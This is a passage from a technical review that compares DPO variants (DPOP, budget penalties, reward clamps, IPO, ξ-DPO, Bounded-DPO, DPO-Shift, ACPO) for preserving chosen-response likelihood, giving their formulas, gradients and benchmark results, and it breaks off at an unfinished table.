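DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the reference model's log-probability as the threshold. Let D be the fall in the chosen response's log-probability, log[π_ref(y_w)/π(y_w)], measured in nats (units of natural logarithm). With m as the reward difference, Chen and colleagues write the loss for one pair as

L = −log σ( m − λ · max(0, D) )

If the chosen response is at or above its starting likelihood, the loss is the same as in plain DPO. If its log-likelihood has fallen by 10 nats and λ (lambda) is 0.5, the loss equals the DPO loss for a reward difference 5 lower.

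Cho and colleagues express the penalty in units of implicit reward, as λ · max(0, −r̂(y_w)), which equals λβ · max(0, D). Their λ must therefore be 1/β times as large as the λ in the formula above to have the same effect. They followed Pal and colleagues in setting λ to 5, with β at 0.1, which is equivalent to λ = 0.5 in that formula. Copying λ = 5 from one version into the other makes the penalty ten times too strong or too weak, or a hundred times if β is 0.01.

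While D is positive, a gradient step on the DPOP loss moves the parameters by a multiple of

σ(λD − m) · [(β + λ) · ∇log π(y_w) − β · ∇log π(y_l)]

With beta at 0.1 and lambda at 0.5, the update weights the chosen response's gradient six times as heavily as the rejected one's, whereas DPO weights them equally. A small step therefore raises the chosen response's likelihood unless g_w·g_l exceeds 6‖g_w‖².

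The weakness is that the penalty sits inside the sigmoid. The loss depends only on m − λD, so a model can offset the penalty by lowering the likelihood of the rejected response, which raises m. In the earlier worked example, the chosen response fell by 20 nats and the rejected one by 70, for a DPO loss of 0.0067. DPOP gives the same loss if the rejected response falls by 170 nats. To keep the loss unchanged, the rejected response must fall by a further six nats for each nat that the chosen response loses, compared with one under DPO, but a model can still do this. Cho and colleagues point out that the DPOP loss therefore still reaches its minimum when the rejected response has zero probability and the chosen one has any probability above zero.

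Their toy experiment shows a milder version of the problem. They trained a small neural network on four prompts with four possible responses each, two of which were absent from the preference data. DPOP stopped the chosen responses from losing probability, but on one prompt the chosen response ended with almost the same probability as it started with, and some absent responses stayed too probable. Partly for this reason, Cho and colleagues proposed Bounded-DPO, which limits the rejected response's influence.

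DPOP preserved likelihood much better than DPO in a real language model. In the 100-epoch run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the chosen responses became more probable with DPOP and less probable with DPO, and the KL divergence from the reference model was 240 with DPOP and 372 with DPO. After training of ordinary length, however, the two methods had similar benchmark scores. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 26.5 with DPOP and 25.3 with DPO, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.5 with DPOP and 72.7 with DPO. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 29.0% with DPOP and 27.5% with DPO, a difference of 21 problems, which is less than one standard error. Each figure comes from a single run.

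### A budget for the fall

Chen and colleagues moved the penalty outside the sigmoid and subtracted an allowance, δ (delta):

L = DPO loss + λ · max(0, D − δ)

They call this budget-controlled regularisation and set lambda to 1. With a delta of 4, the log-probability of the chosen response can fall by 4 nats without any penalty, which makes the response about 55 times less probable (e^4). A fall of 10 nats adds 10 − 4 = 6 to the loss.

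Making the rejected response less likely cannot offset that 6. The DPO loss for a pair starts at 0.69 and cannot go below zero, so exceeding the budget by more than 0.69 nats adds more to the total loss than DPO can remove on that pair. The table compares the extra weight each penalty puts on ∇log π(y_w), with beta at 0.1 and DPOP's lambda at 0.5.

| | Chosen response down 3 nats | Chosen response down 10 nats |
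|---|---|---|
| Budget penalty, any reward difference | 0 | 1 |
| DPOP, reward difference of 5 | 0.015 | 0.25 |
| DPOP, reward difference of 10 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |

If the chosen response's log-likelihood has fallen by 10 nats, lowering the rejected response's by another 50 nats raises the reward difference from 5 to 10 and weakens DPOP's penalty by a factor of 75. The budget penalty does not weaken, and beyond the threshold it acts like a summed NLL term with an alpha of 1.

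The allowed fall in log-likelihood, delta, applies to each response separately, unlike the constraint on average likelihood that Wang and colleagues used to justify the NLL term. It is a total in nats, regardless of the response's length. A delta of 4 allows an average fall of 0.2 nats per token in a 20-token answer but only 0.01 in a 400-token answer, so the penalty is much stricter for long answers.

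Other researchers have used a smoother floor. *mDPO* (2024), which trained a model on images and text, added the separate loss −log σ(r̂(y_w) − δ), where delta is now a minimum for the chosen response's implicit reward. This loss has no sharp threshold, so it still pulls the chosen response's likelihood up a little when the reward is above delta. The pull never exceeds beta, so with beta at 0.1 it is at most a tenth of the budget penalty's. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applied the same loss to audio models with delta at 0.

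*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) also puts a threshold on the rejected response. Its loss combines an NLL term for the chosen response with a penalty on rejected tokens that become too improbable. The penalty grows quickly once a token's probability drops below about 29% (a delta of 1.25 nats), which is high for a threshold meant for extremely unlikely tokens.

### The experiments on Llama and Mistral

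Chen and colleagues compared these losses on two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt. A judge model chose the best answer by comparing two, keeping the winner and comparing it with the next. The judge was Llama-3.1-70B for the best dataset and Llama-3.1-8B for another. For a third dataset, the reward model ArmoRM scored the answers.

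They trained for one epoch in batches of 128 and tried eight learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶. The other settings varied by loss:

| Loss | Values tried | Combinations, including learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | beta 0.01, 0.1 | 16 |
| DPOP | beta 0.01, 0.1; lambda 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 48 |
| DPO with budget | beta 0.01, 0.1; delta 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 80 |
| SimPO | beta 2.5, 5, 10; margin 0.1, 0.5 | 48 |
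| SimPO with budget | as SimPO; delta 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 240 |
| CPO | as SimPO; lambda 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 144 |

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) here means SimPO plus a length-averaged negative log-likelihood (NLL) term with weight lambda. SimPO has no reference model, so its budget penalty applies when the average NLL per token exceeds delta. Delta is therefore a limit on the NLL itself rather than a permitted fall in likelihood.

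Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct judged the final answers, because Chen and colleagues had limited access to GPT-4. The table gives win rates in per cent for the models trained on pairs from the 70B judge.

| Loss | Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 47.6 | 71.4 | 25.0 | 56.7 |
| DPO | 73.1 | 80.5 | 67.8 | 71.8 |
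| DPOP | 54.2 | 73.9 | 41.3 | 65.4 |
| DPO with budget | 74.4 | 79.3 | 67.4 | 71.5 |
| SimPO | 85.3 | 89.3 | 61.1 | 70.8 |
| SimPO with budget | 85.9 | 89.3 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| CPO | 79.7 | 83.4 | 48.6 | 71.1 |

DPOP did far worse than DPO on both models. With a lambda of 0.5, the chosen responses lost less likelihood than under DPO, and with a lambda of 5 they lost none. The chosen response also had the higher implicit reward in a smaller share of pairs than under DPO, especially with the larger lambda. The penalty preserved likelihood but kept the models from learning the preferences, so they stayed closer to where they started. The worse results probably did not come from training offsetting the penalty by suppressing the rejected responses.

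The budget removed nearly all of that deficit. However, it differs from DPOP in both the position of the penalty and the size of the allowance. The smallest delta in the search was 1, so no run had the penalty outside the sigmoid with no allowance. The experiments therefore do not show which change mattered.

The budget did not clearly improve win rates over plain DPO and SimPO. Chen and colleagues also tested it with IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss, making six comparisons in total on each benchmark. The budgeted version scored higher in five of the six on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard it scored lower in five and tied in the other. The largest change was a drop of 7.7 points for SimPO on Mistral.

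Chen and colleagues claim a more modest benefit, that the budget preserves more likelihood with about the same performance. On Llama, the chosen responses had an average NLL per token of 2.03 under budgeted SimPO (a perplexity of about 7.6) and 2.47 under plain SimPO (about 11.8). Both runs had probably moved far from the starting model, since Llama itself wrote the chosen responses and models usually assign their own writing a much lower NLL. For example, figures from Shen and colleagues imply an NLL of about 0.3 per token for Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers.

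### When a small fall goes with better answers

Chen and colleagues allowed some fall in likelihood because of an earlier result in the same work. They had plotted AlpacaEval win rate against the log-likelihood of chosen responses for many checkpoints and settings. As likelihood fell, the win rate first rose and then declined.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern with different models and a different judge. They trained the 7B and 35B versions of Cohere's Command R with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each. They used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The best win probabilities usually came at intermediate likelihoods of the chosen responses. A curve with one bend fitted the results with about 25% less error than a straight line.

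Shi and colleagues attribute the early improvement to diversity, because models that gave the chosen responses a lower likelihood wrote more diverse answers. But likelihood also falls as training continues, so the pattern could mean only that training improves the model at first and later harms it. In that case, stopping early would work as well as a budget. Chen and colleagues have some evidence against this, since among models with similarly high likelihoods, those trained with a budget had better win rates than those trained without one.

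In the Command R experiments, models with higher likelihoods for the chosen responses scored better on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two tests of factual recall. A developer who uses only chat win rate to decide how far likelihood may fall could miss a loss in factual recall.

Shi and colleagues suggest two signs that likelihood has fallen too far, neither of which requires a fixed delta. Both are based on the ten most probable next tokens. The first is when the spread of probability among those tokens (their entropy) stops growing and starts to shrink. For DPO and IPO, this reversal often coincided with the peak in win probability. The second, seen with the hinge loss, is a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes odd choices such as switching language more likely.

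Whether the chosen response should lose likelihood at all also depends on the base model. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, give the example of a model that usually writes answers scoring 9 out of 10 and is trained on pairs whose chosen responses score 8. Raising the likelihood of those responses would make the model worse. They estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback. They therefore offer one loss that raises the chosen response's likelihood, for when the chosen responses are better than the model's own, and another that lowers it, for when they are worse.

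### The same likelihood term on two base models

Chen and colleagues avoided that mismatch by having each model generate its own pairs. Adding an NLL term to SimPO still had opposite effects on the two models when the 8B judge ranked the pairs. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates.

| Base model and source of ranking | SimPO | CPO (SimPO with NLL term) | Effect of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ArmoRM | 65.2 | 55.7 | −9.5 |
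| Llama, 8B judge | 66.8 | 82.9 | +16.1 |
| Llama, 70B judge | 85.3 | 79.7 | −5.6 |
| Mistral, 8B judge | 57.4 | 47.4 | −10.0 |
| Mistral, 70B judge | 61.1 | 48.6 | −12.4 |

The two rows for the 8B judge are a reason not to copy a recipe from one base model to another. The NLL term made Llama's results worse with both of the other datasets, so these rows do not show that Llama needs the term and Mistral does not. The exception with the 8B judge may come from a poor SimPO run. When the 70B judge replaced the 8B judge, SimPO gained 18.6 points on Llama, while DPO gained only 0.3. SimPO's Arena-Hard score was also low with the 8B judge's pairs, at 80.0 compared with 84.1 for ArmoRM's pairs and 89.3 for the 70B judge's.

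The term's measured effect also depends on the benchmark. On Mistral, it lowered the AlpacaEval score by 10 to 12 points but changed the Arena-Hard score by less than half a point.

### One judge and separately tuned runs

All these win rates are based on Mixtral's judgements. Mixtral agreed more often with the 70B judge's rankings than with ArmoRM's (82% against 75% for Llama's answers), so part of the benefit of the "best" data may come from matching Mixtral's preferences. Chen and colleagues told Mixtral to ignore length but do not report how long the answers were.

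Length can change the order of methods. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, trained Gemma-2-9B-it with both DPO and SimPO. DPO had the higher raw AlpacaEval win rate, 70.4% against 66.1%, but SimPO led by 73.1% to 66.9% after correction for length. (Sun's own method is also called DPOP, but it penalises the reference model's most likely answer and has nothing to do with DPO-Positive.)

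Tuning each loss separately is fairer than using the settings that suit DPO for all of them, but it favours losses with more settings to try. If scores varied randomly and independently between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 80 would beat the best of 16 by about 1.3 points on average. Budgeted DPO beat DPO by 1.2 points on AlpacaEval with Llama. Settings are not in fact independent, but the calculation shows that a gap of this size is weak evidence of a better loss.

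Only repeated runs with different random seeds can show how much of such a gap is noise. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that in reinforcement learning, changing the settings usually mattered more than changing the seed, but among the best quarter of settings the two mattered about equally. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, found that variation between training runs was about twice the error from the limited number of test questions.

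If that ratio held for the Llama experiments, the difference between two single runs on AlpacaEval would have a standard error of about 5 points. DPOP's 19-point deficit and the 16-point gain from the NLL term would still be convincing, at least as descriptions of those runs, but none of the budget's effects on AlpacaEval would be.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used the opposite design, training 20 DPO variants with the same learning rate and data, and five seeds each. With plain DPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 49.8% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9%, but its lead was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. DPOP, one of the 20 variants, therefore did not differ significantly from DPO. A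 deficit as large as the one in the chat experiments would probably have shown up, but the shared settings may have disadvantaged some losses.

Li also found that SimPO ranked last of five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters but first at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% on GSM8K against 83.9% for DPO. The larger models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but in a check at 3 billion parameters, LoRA made little difference. The ranking of losses can therefore change with model size, even within one model family.

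## Clamping the reward difference and bounding the rejected answer's influence

NLL terms and one-sided penalties act on the chosen response's likelihood. A developer can instead limit how much the loss falls when training pushes the two responses apart, either by capping the reward difference or by giving less weight to a drop in the rejected response's likelihood.

### A hard limit on the reward difference

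A two-sided clamp with limit c replaces the reward difference m with

min(c, max(−c, m))

before computing the DPO loss. Between −c and c, the pair keeps its ordinary DPO weight, σ(−m). Outside that range the clamped value stays constant however m moves, so the pair's gradient is zero. An upper limit alone uses min(c, m).

With beta at 0.1, a limit of 2 is a log-ratio gap of 20 nats. The table gives each pair's weight at that limit.

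| Reward difference | Log-ratio gap | DPO | Two-sided clamp | Upper limit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −50 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.993 |
| −1 | −10 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.0067 | 0 | 0 |

The two-sided clamp removes the gradient from the pairs that DPO weights most heavily. If training on other pairs pushes a pair's reward difference below −2, its own gradient can no longer raise it. In DPO, every pair starts at zero, so the difference must fall by more than 2 before this happens. SimPO has no reference model, so some pairs are badly ranked from the start, and a two-sided clamp could remove their gradients from the first step onward. An upper limit alone removes the gradient only from pairs that the model has already learned to rank correctly.

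Capping the reward difference m at 5 may change little, because DPO's weight on a pair falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.0067 at m = 5. If the gradients kept the same length and direction, plain gradient descent would need about 18 times as many steps to bring a pair from m = 0 to 5 as to bring it to 2. A smaller maximum matters more once most pairs are nearly learned. In a batch with 90 pairs at m = 3 and 10 at m = 0, the 90 learned pairs still supply almost half of the total weight, and a maximum of 2 would remove their entire share.

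### What a clamp leaves unprotected

Clamping the reward difference does not restore likelihood that the chosen response has already lost. Suppose the chosen response's log-likelihood has fallen by 20 nats and the rejected one's by 40. The reward difference is 2, which reaches the limit, so the gradient is zero and that pair's loss does nothing to raise the chosen response's likelihood. Pairs are likely to reach the limit this way, since Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes DPO as typically widening the margin by suppressing the rejected response.

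A pair's reward difference also keeps changing after the pair stops contributing to the gradient, because training on other pairs updates the same parameters. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter vision-language model with DPO for one epoch, and the reward difference reached about 27. At that level, a pair's own gradient weight is around 2 × 10⁻¹². Each pair also took part in only one update, so almost all of the difference must have come from training on other pairs. An upper limit would have slowed this growth by removing the gradient from pairs above it, but training on pairs below it would still have increased the difference.

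A limited search found no controlled comparison of DPO with and without a hard clamp on the reward difference. Training code from Cerebras, a chip company, clamps only the DPOP penalty. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) clips the target that the reward difference should exceed, and *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) clips probability ratios between the current model and a recent snapshot.

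The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is closely related to clamped DPO, and both Cerebras and PyTorch provide it. Its gradient is zero once m reaches 1, which is a gap of 10 nats at a beta of 0.1. Below that point, every pair has equal weight in the gradient, however badly the model ranks it, so the hinge loss differs from clamped DPO in how it weights pairs as well as in its limit.

The hinge loss and DPO give similar results. Cho and colleagues measured 25.7 on IFEval with the hinge loss and 25.3 with DPO, using Qwen2.5-0.5B. In *BPO*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over five competition-level tests. The hinge loss scored 41.7% and DPO 41.0%, but one more correct answer on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, accounts for nearly all of that difference.

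### Losses with a finite target

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the log-ratio gap d a target:

L = (d − 1/(2β))²

Afanasyev and Iov describe IPO as a remedy for the way DPO pushes rewards towards infinity when one response always wins. IPO's target is finite even for such a pair, at 5 nats when beta is 0.1 and 50 nats when beta is 0.01. In units of implicit reward, the target is 0.5 at every beta, far below the values that DPO often reaches. This low target may explain why Huang and colleagues found that the chosen response's reward hardly moved under IPO.

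The gradient of the IPO loss is 2(d − 1/(2β)) times the difference between the two log-probability gradients. When d is below the target of 1/(2β), the update goes in the same direction as DPO's. Above the target, IPO lowers the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's until d returns to the target, whereas a clamp would give zero gradient past its limit. Neither method controls the absolute likelihoods of the two responses.

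Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, set a target for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. With a_w and a_l as the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, they define the ratio margin

ρ = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

and minimise the square of ξ − ρ, with a gate that almost removes the gradient once ρ exceeds ξ (xi). There is no reference model and no beta. If the chosen response has an NLL of 0.8 per token and the rejected one 1.2, ρ is 0.4/2.0, or 0.2.

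Doubling both NLLs leaves ρ at 0.2, although the chosen response's perplexity rises from 2.2 to 5.0. The bound therefore limits relative separation but does not prevent the chosen likelihood from falling. During training, Fan and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant, so each pair's gradients with respect to the two average log-probabilities are equal in magnitude. Differentiating the whole ratio would have put 1.5 times as much weight on the chosen response as on the rejected one in this example.

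Xi is set to the 95th percentile of ρ, computed over all pairs under the starting model, if a strong reward model ranked the pairs, or to the 99.9th percentile if a weaker one did. Across the four datasets, xi ranged from 0.28 to 0.9. At 0.28, the target NLL for the rejected answer is about 1.8 times that of the chosen answer, and at 0.9 it is 19 times. Lowering the percentile to the 90th in the first case, or the 97th in the second, lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 score by about one point.

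| Base model and data | Before | DPO | SimPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, weaker reward model | 24.0 | 40.2 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, weaker reward model | 19.0 | 20.3 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, stronger reward model | 24.0 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruction-tuned, stronger reward model | 48.7 | 70.4 | 72.4 | 75.4 |

The scores are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates. The chosen response's reward rose steadily under ξ-DPO and drifted down under AlphaDPO, a variant of SimPO.

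Changing the gate gives the most useful evidence about clamps. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the stronger reward model, the usual gate scored 57.5%, and a strict gate, with zero gradient beyond xi, scored 57.2%. Without a gate, the squared loss pulled well-separated pairs back towards xi, and the model scored 21.7%, lower than before training. Stopping the gradient at the limit therefore worked much better than reversing it. But IPO also reverses the gradient and scored 40.6% on the same data, so reversal does not always do that much damage. The experiment also doesn't show whether stopping the gradient completely is any better than letting it fade, as DPO does.

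SLIME, whose likelihood terms the previous section described, has a hard stop as well. Let Δ be the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's. The third part of the loss is

max(0, 1.5 − Δ) · σ(−2.5(Δ − 1))

It reaches zero at Δ = 1.5, when the typical chosen token is about 4.5 times as probable as the typical rejected one. The second factor already weakens the push as Δ passes 1. SLIME's NLL term keeps raising the chosen response's probability beyond Δ = 1.5, which a clamp alone would not do.

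Afanasyev and Iov compared SLIME with DPO and SimPO after supervised fine-tuning on a third of UltraFeedback. The table gives MT-Bench scores.

| Base model | Fine-tuned only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |

SLIME's lead over DPO mostly disappears on Arena-Hard, where DPO is ahead on Llama (11.1 against 9.7) and SLIME is slightly ahead on the other two models. Removing the hard stop on Gemma lowered MT-Bench from 6.15 to 5.90, while removing the NLL term lowered it to 5.21. The effect of the hard stop is hard to distinguish from noise, because changing the exponent in the rejected-token penalty from 2.5 to 2 or 3 lowered the score by 0.4 or 0.5 points, and one would not normally expect a change in either direction to lower it that much.

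### Bounded-DPO

Cho and colleagues bound only the rejected response's part of the reward difference. In Bounded-DPO, a mixture of the trained and reference models replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected response:

π_mix(y_l) = λ · π(y_l) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l)

m_B = β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π_mix(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

The loss is −log σ(m_B), which is ordinary DPO when lambda is 1 and does not depend on the rejected response when lambda is 0. For values in between, π_mix(y_l) cannot fall below (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l), so suppressing the rejected response can add at most −β log(1 − λ) to m_B. At the recommended lambda of 0.5 and a beta of 0.1, this maximum is 0.069.

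| Fall in the rejected response's log-probability | Added to m in DPO | Added to m_B | Weight on the rejected gradient, relative to the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 nat | 0.1 | 0.038 | 0.27 |
| 3 nats | 0.3 | 0.064 | 0.047 |
| 10 nats | 1.0 | 0.069 | 0.00005 |

In DPO, the relative weight in the last column is always 1. In Bounded-DPO, the rejected response has almost no influence once its log-probability has fallen by a few nats. After that, the loss can decrease only if the chosen response becomes more probable. Training then resembles supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, but it weakens as that response becomes more likely.

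The bound on the chosen probability follows in two steps. If a pair's loss is no higher than at the start, then π(y_w)/π_mix(y_l) is at least π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l). Since π_mix(y_l) is at least (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l),

π(y_w) ≥ (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_w)

With lambda at 0.5, the chosen response can lose at most half its probability, which lowers its total log-probability by at most 0.69 nats. Cho and colleagues also prove that the loss is lowest when the chosen response has a probability of 1 and the rejected response has a probability of 0. In the earlier three-response example, this rules out the solution that splits probability between the best and worst responses.

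Both proofs assume a dataset with a single pair. With many pairs, training lowers the average loss, so one pair's loss can rise while the others improve, and the likelihood of its chosen response can fall below the bound. Bounded-DPO still gives such a pair far more weight than DPO does. In the worked example, where the chosen response's log-likelihood fell by 20 nats and the rejected one's by 70, DPO gave the pair a weight of 0.0067. Bounded-DPO has a loss of 2.07 for the same pair and gives it a weight of 0.87, nearly all of which goes toward raising the chosen response's likelihood.

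In the toy task with four prompts, Bounded-DPO and DPO with an NLL term both made the chosen responses more probable and suppressed the responses absent from the data. In the 100-epoch run on 1% of UltraFeedback, Bounded-DPO raised the likelihood of the chosen responses, lowered that of the rejected ones, and stayed closest to the reference model.

| Loss | KL divergence after 100 epochs | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
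|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 372 | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5% |
| DPO with NLL term | 347 | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9% |
| DPOP | 240 | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0% |
| Bounded-DPO | 177 | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0% |

The benchmark scores come from separate runs of ordinary length. Bounded-DPO came first on every measure and beat DPO at every lambda that Cho and colleagues tried. But its lead over DPO on GSM8K is 33 problems, about 1.4 standard errors, and its leads on IFEval are less than one standard error. Each method's reported scores also come from its best combination of learning rate and epoch count. The KL figures are stronger evidence, although they come from an extreme run that no developer would use.

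Sun and colleagues remove the incentive in a different way. Their loss replaces the reward difference with min(r̂(y_w), −α · r̂(y_l)), where alpha is a scaling factor, set to 0.3 in the comparison of losses below. In the worked example the rewards were −2 and −7, so the minimum is −2, the chosen response's reward, and the whole gradient goes to the chosen response. Making the rejected response even less likely cannot reduce the loss until the chosen response becomes more likely.

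This raised average accuracy on the five mathematics tests from 41.0% to 44.5% with DPO's logistic loss, and from 41.7% to 46.7% with the hinge loss. The hinge-loss version scored 5.7 points higher than plain DPO, and 4.7 of those points come from AIME, where it solved nine problems and DPO solved two. The base model had solved seven, so much of the gain on AIME comes from avoiding the drop that DPO caused.

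### DPO-Shift and the cost to reward accuracy

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f slightly below 1:

L = −log σ( r̂(y_w) − f · r̂(y_l) )

In the earlier gradient notation, one small step from the same point changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − f · g_w·g_l. Relative to DPO, this adds (1 − f) · g_w·g_l to the change in the chosen log-probability and (1 − f) · (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²) to the change in the margin. The chosen term is positive when g_w·g_l is positive, and the margin term is negative when g_w·g_l is less than ‖g_l‖². On UltraFeedback, with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the chosen term was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the margin term was negative for 81.7%. For most pairs, a smaller f therefore preserves more of the chosen likelihood but separates the responses less.

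The experiments followed the same pattern. As f rose from 0.5 to 0.95, the chosen responses became less likely and reward accuracy increased. Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. At 0.9 and 0.95, accuracy was close to DPO's, and the chosen responses were still more probable than under DPO. Even a factor of 0.99 visibly shifted their likelihood. A factor of 1.05 soon made Llama-3-8B produce unreadable text.

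Such a small change may matter because the DPO loss stays the same when both responses' log-probabilities fall by the same amount. With f at 0.95 and beta at 0.1, a shared fall of 100 nats lowers the quantity inside σ by 0.5, which raises the DPO-Shift loss. Lowering the rejected response's log-probability alone still raises that quantity by 95% as much as in DPO, without any limit, so DPO-Shift, unlike Bounded-DPO, does not bound the rejected response's influence.

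At f = 0.95, DPO-Shift had a perplexity of 4.5 on the chosen test responses, compared with 19.0 for DPO. The chosen responses were therefore more likely under DPO-Shift than under DPO, but without the starting model's perplexity we can't tell whether DPO-Shift made them less likely than before training. Its answers did not clearly improve, since its MT-Bench scores at that setting, judged by GPT-4o, were no higher than DPO's.

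| Factor f | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| Rising from 0.95 to 1 during training | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Yang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO in direct comparisons when f was close to 1. The judge in those comparisons saw the dataset's chosen response and scored answers partly on how close they were to it, which favours a method designed to keep the chosen response likely.

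### ACPO

Asymmetric Constrained Preference Optimization (ACPO) varies the factor during training. Huang and colleagues set a target for the reward difference that grows with length, τ = 0.1 · (|y_w| + |y_l|), and compute

α̂ = (r̂(y_w) − τ) / r̂(y_l)

They clamp α̂ to between 0.3 and 0.95, treat it as a constant when computing gradients, and use it in place of f. When the rejected reward is negative, as it usually is later in training, a pair below its target gets a factor of 0.95. A pair past its target gets a smaller factor, so the loss pushes less on its rejected response.

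Because the implicit reward already includes a beta of 0.1, meeting the target requires the log-probability to rise by an average of one nat per token, a factor of 2.7 in probability. Huang and colleagues understate this when they describe the target as making each token about 1.1 times as probable (e^0.1).

Reducing the factor also has little effect for long responses, because the chosen and rejected gradients have both almost vanished by the time the reduction starts. Whenever α̂ lies strictly between its two limits, the quantity inside σ equals τ, and the pair's whole gradient is weighted by σ(−τ). If the two responses total 300 tokens, τ is 30 and the weight is about 10⁻¹³. If they total 20 tokens, τ is 2 and the weight is 0.12, so the asymmetry can matter for short answers, such as those to multiple-choice questions.

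The experiments used the 14- and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3, an open vision-language model. On the larger model, ACPO's chosen reward ended near +10 and its rejected reward near −20, compared with +2 and −25 under DPO. DPO-Shift, with f at 0.95, gained about half as much chosen reward as ACPO. Under DPO, the chosen reward fell from an earlier peak to +2, which still made the chosen responses about 20 nats more probable than under the reference model, so ACPO prevented the loss of an earlier gain here.

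POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image.

| Training | POPE, 14B | POPE, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| IPO | 88.71 | 85.57 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

On the larger model, ACPO also scored 0.570 on an instruction-following test, compared with 0.500 for DPO. Its lead over DPO on the main hallucination tests was statistically significant. On POPE, though, DPO-Shift with a fixed factor came within 0.22 points of ACPO on the larger model.

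For pairs below the target with a negative rejected reward, ACPO and this DPO-Shift baseline have the same loss, so the difference between them must come from other pairs. It may arise at the start of training, when the rejected response's reward can be positive while the chosen response is still short of the target. In that case the formula gives a negative number, which the clamp raises to 0.3, so the loss acts on the rejected response less than a third as strongly as on the chosen one. Training with a fixed factor of 0.3 for the first few hundred steps would test this explanation, but the test could not use the original 320,000 preference pairs, which are proprietary.

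## KL penalties and adjustable beta

The remedies described so far change how the loss treats the two responses in a pair. Developers can also try to keep the whole model near its reference by adding back the KL penalty that DPO mostly loses, replacing KL with another measure of distance, or adjusting beta during training.

### How a model drifts at any beta

When all the labels for a pair favour the same response, the DPO loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows, whatever the value of beta. Fisch and colleagues study the consequences in a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a probability and ignores word order.

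Suppose such a model has a vocabulary of only four words, "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally probable at the start, and we train it on a pair in which "the cat sat" is the preferred response and "the dog sat" is the rejected one. Gradient descent raises the score of "cat", lowers the score of "dog" by the same amount and leaves the other two scores unchanged.

| Log-ratio gap, d | "the cat sat" | "cat cat cat" | KL(π‖π_ref) | Reward difference, beta 0.1 | Reward difference, beta 1 |
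|---|---|---|---|---|---|
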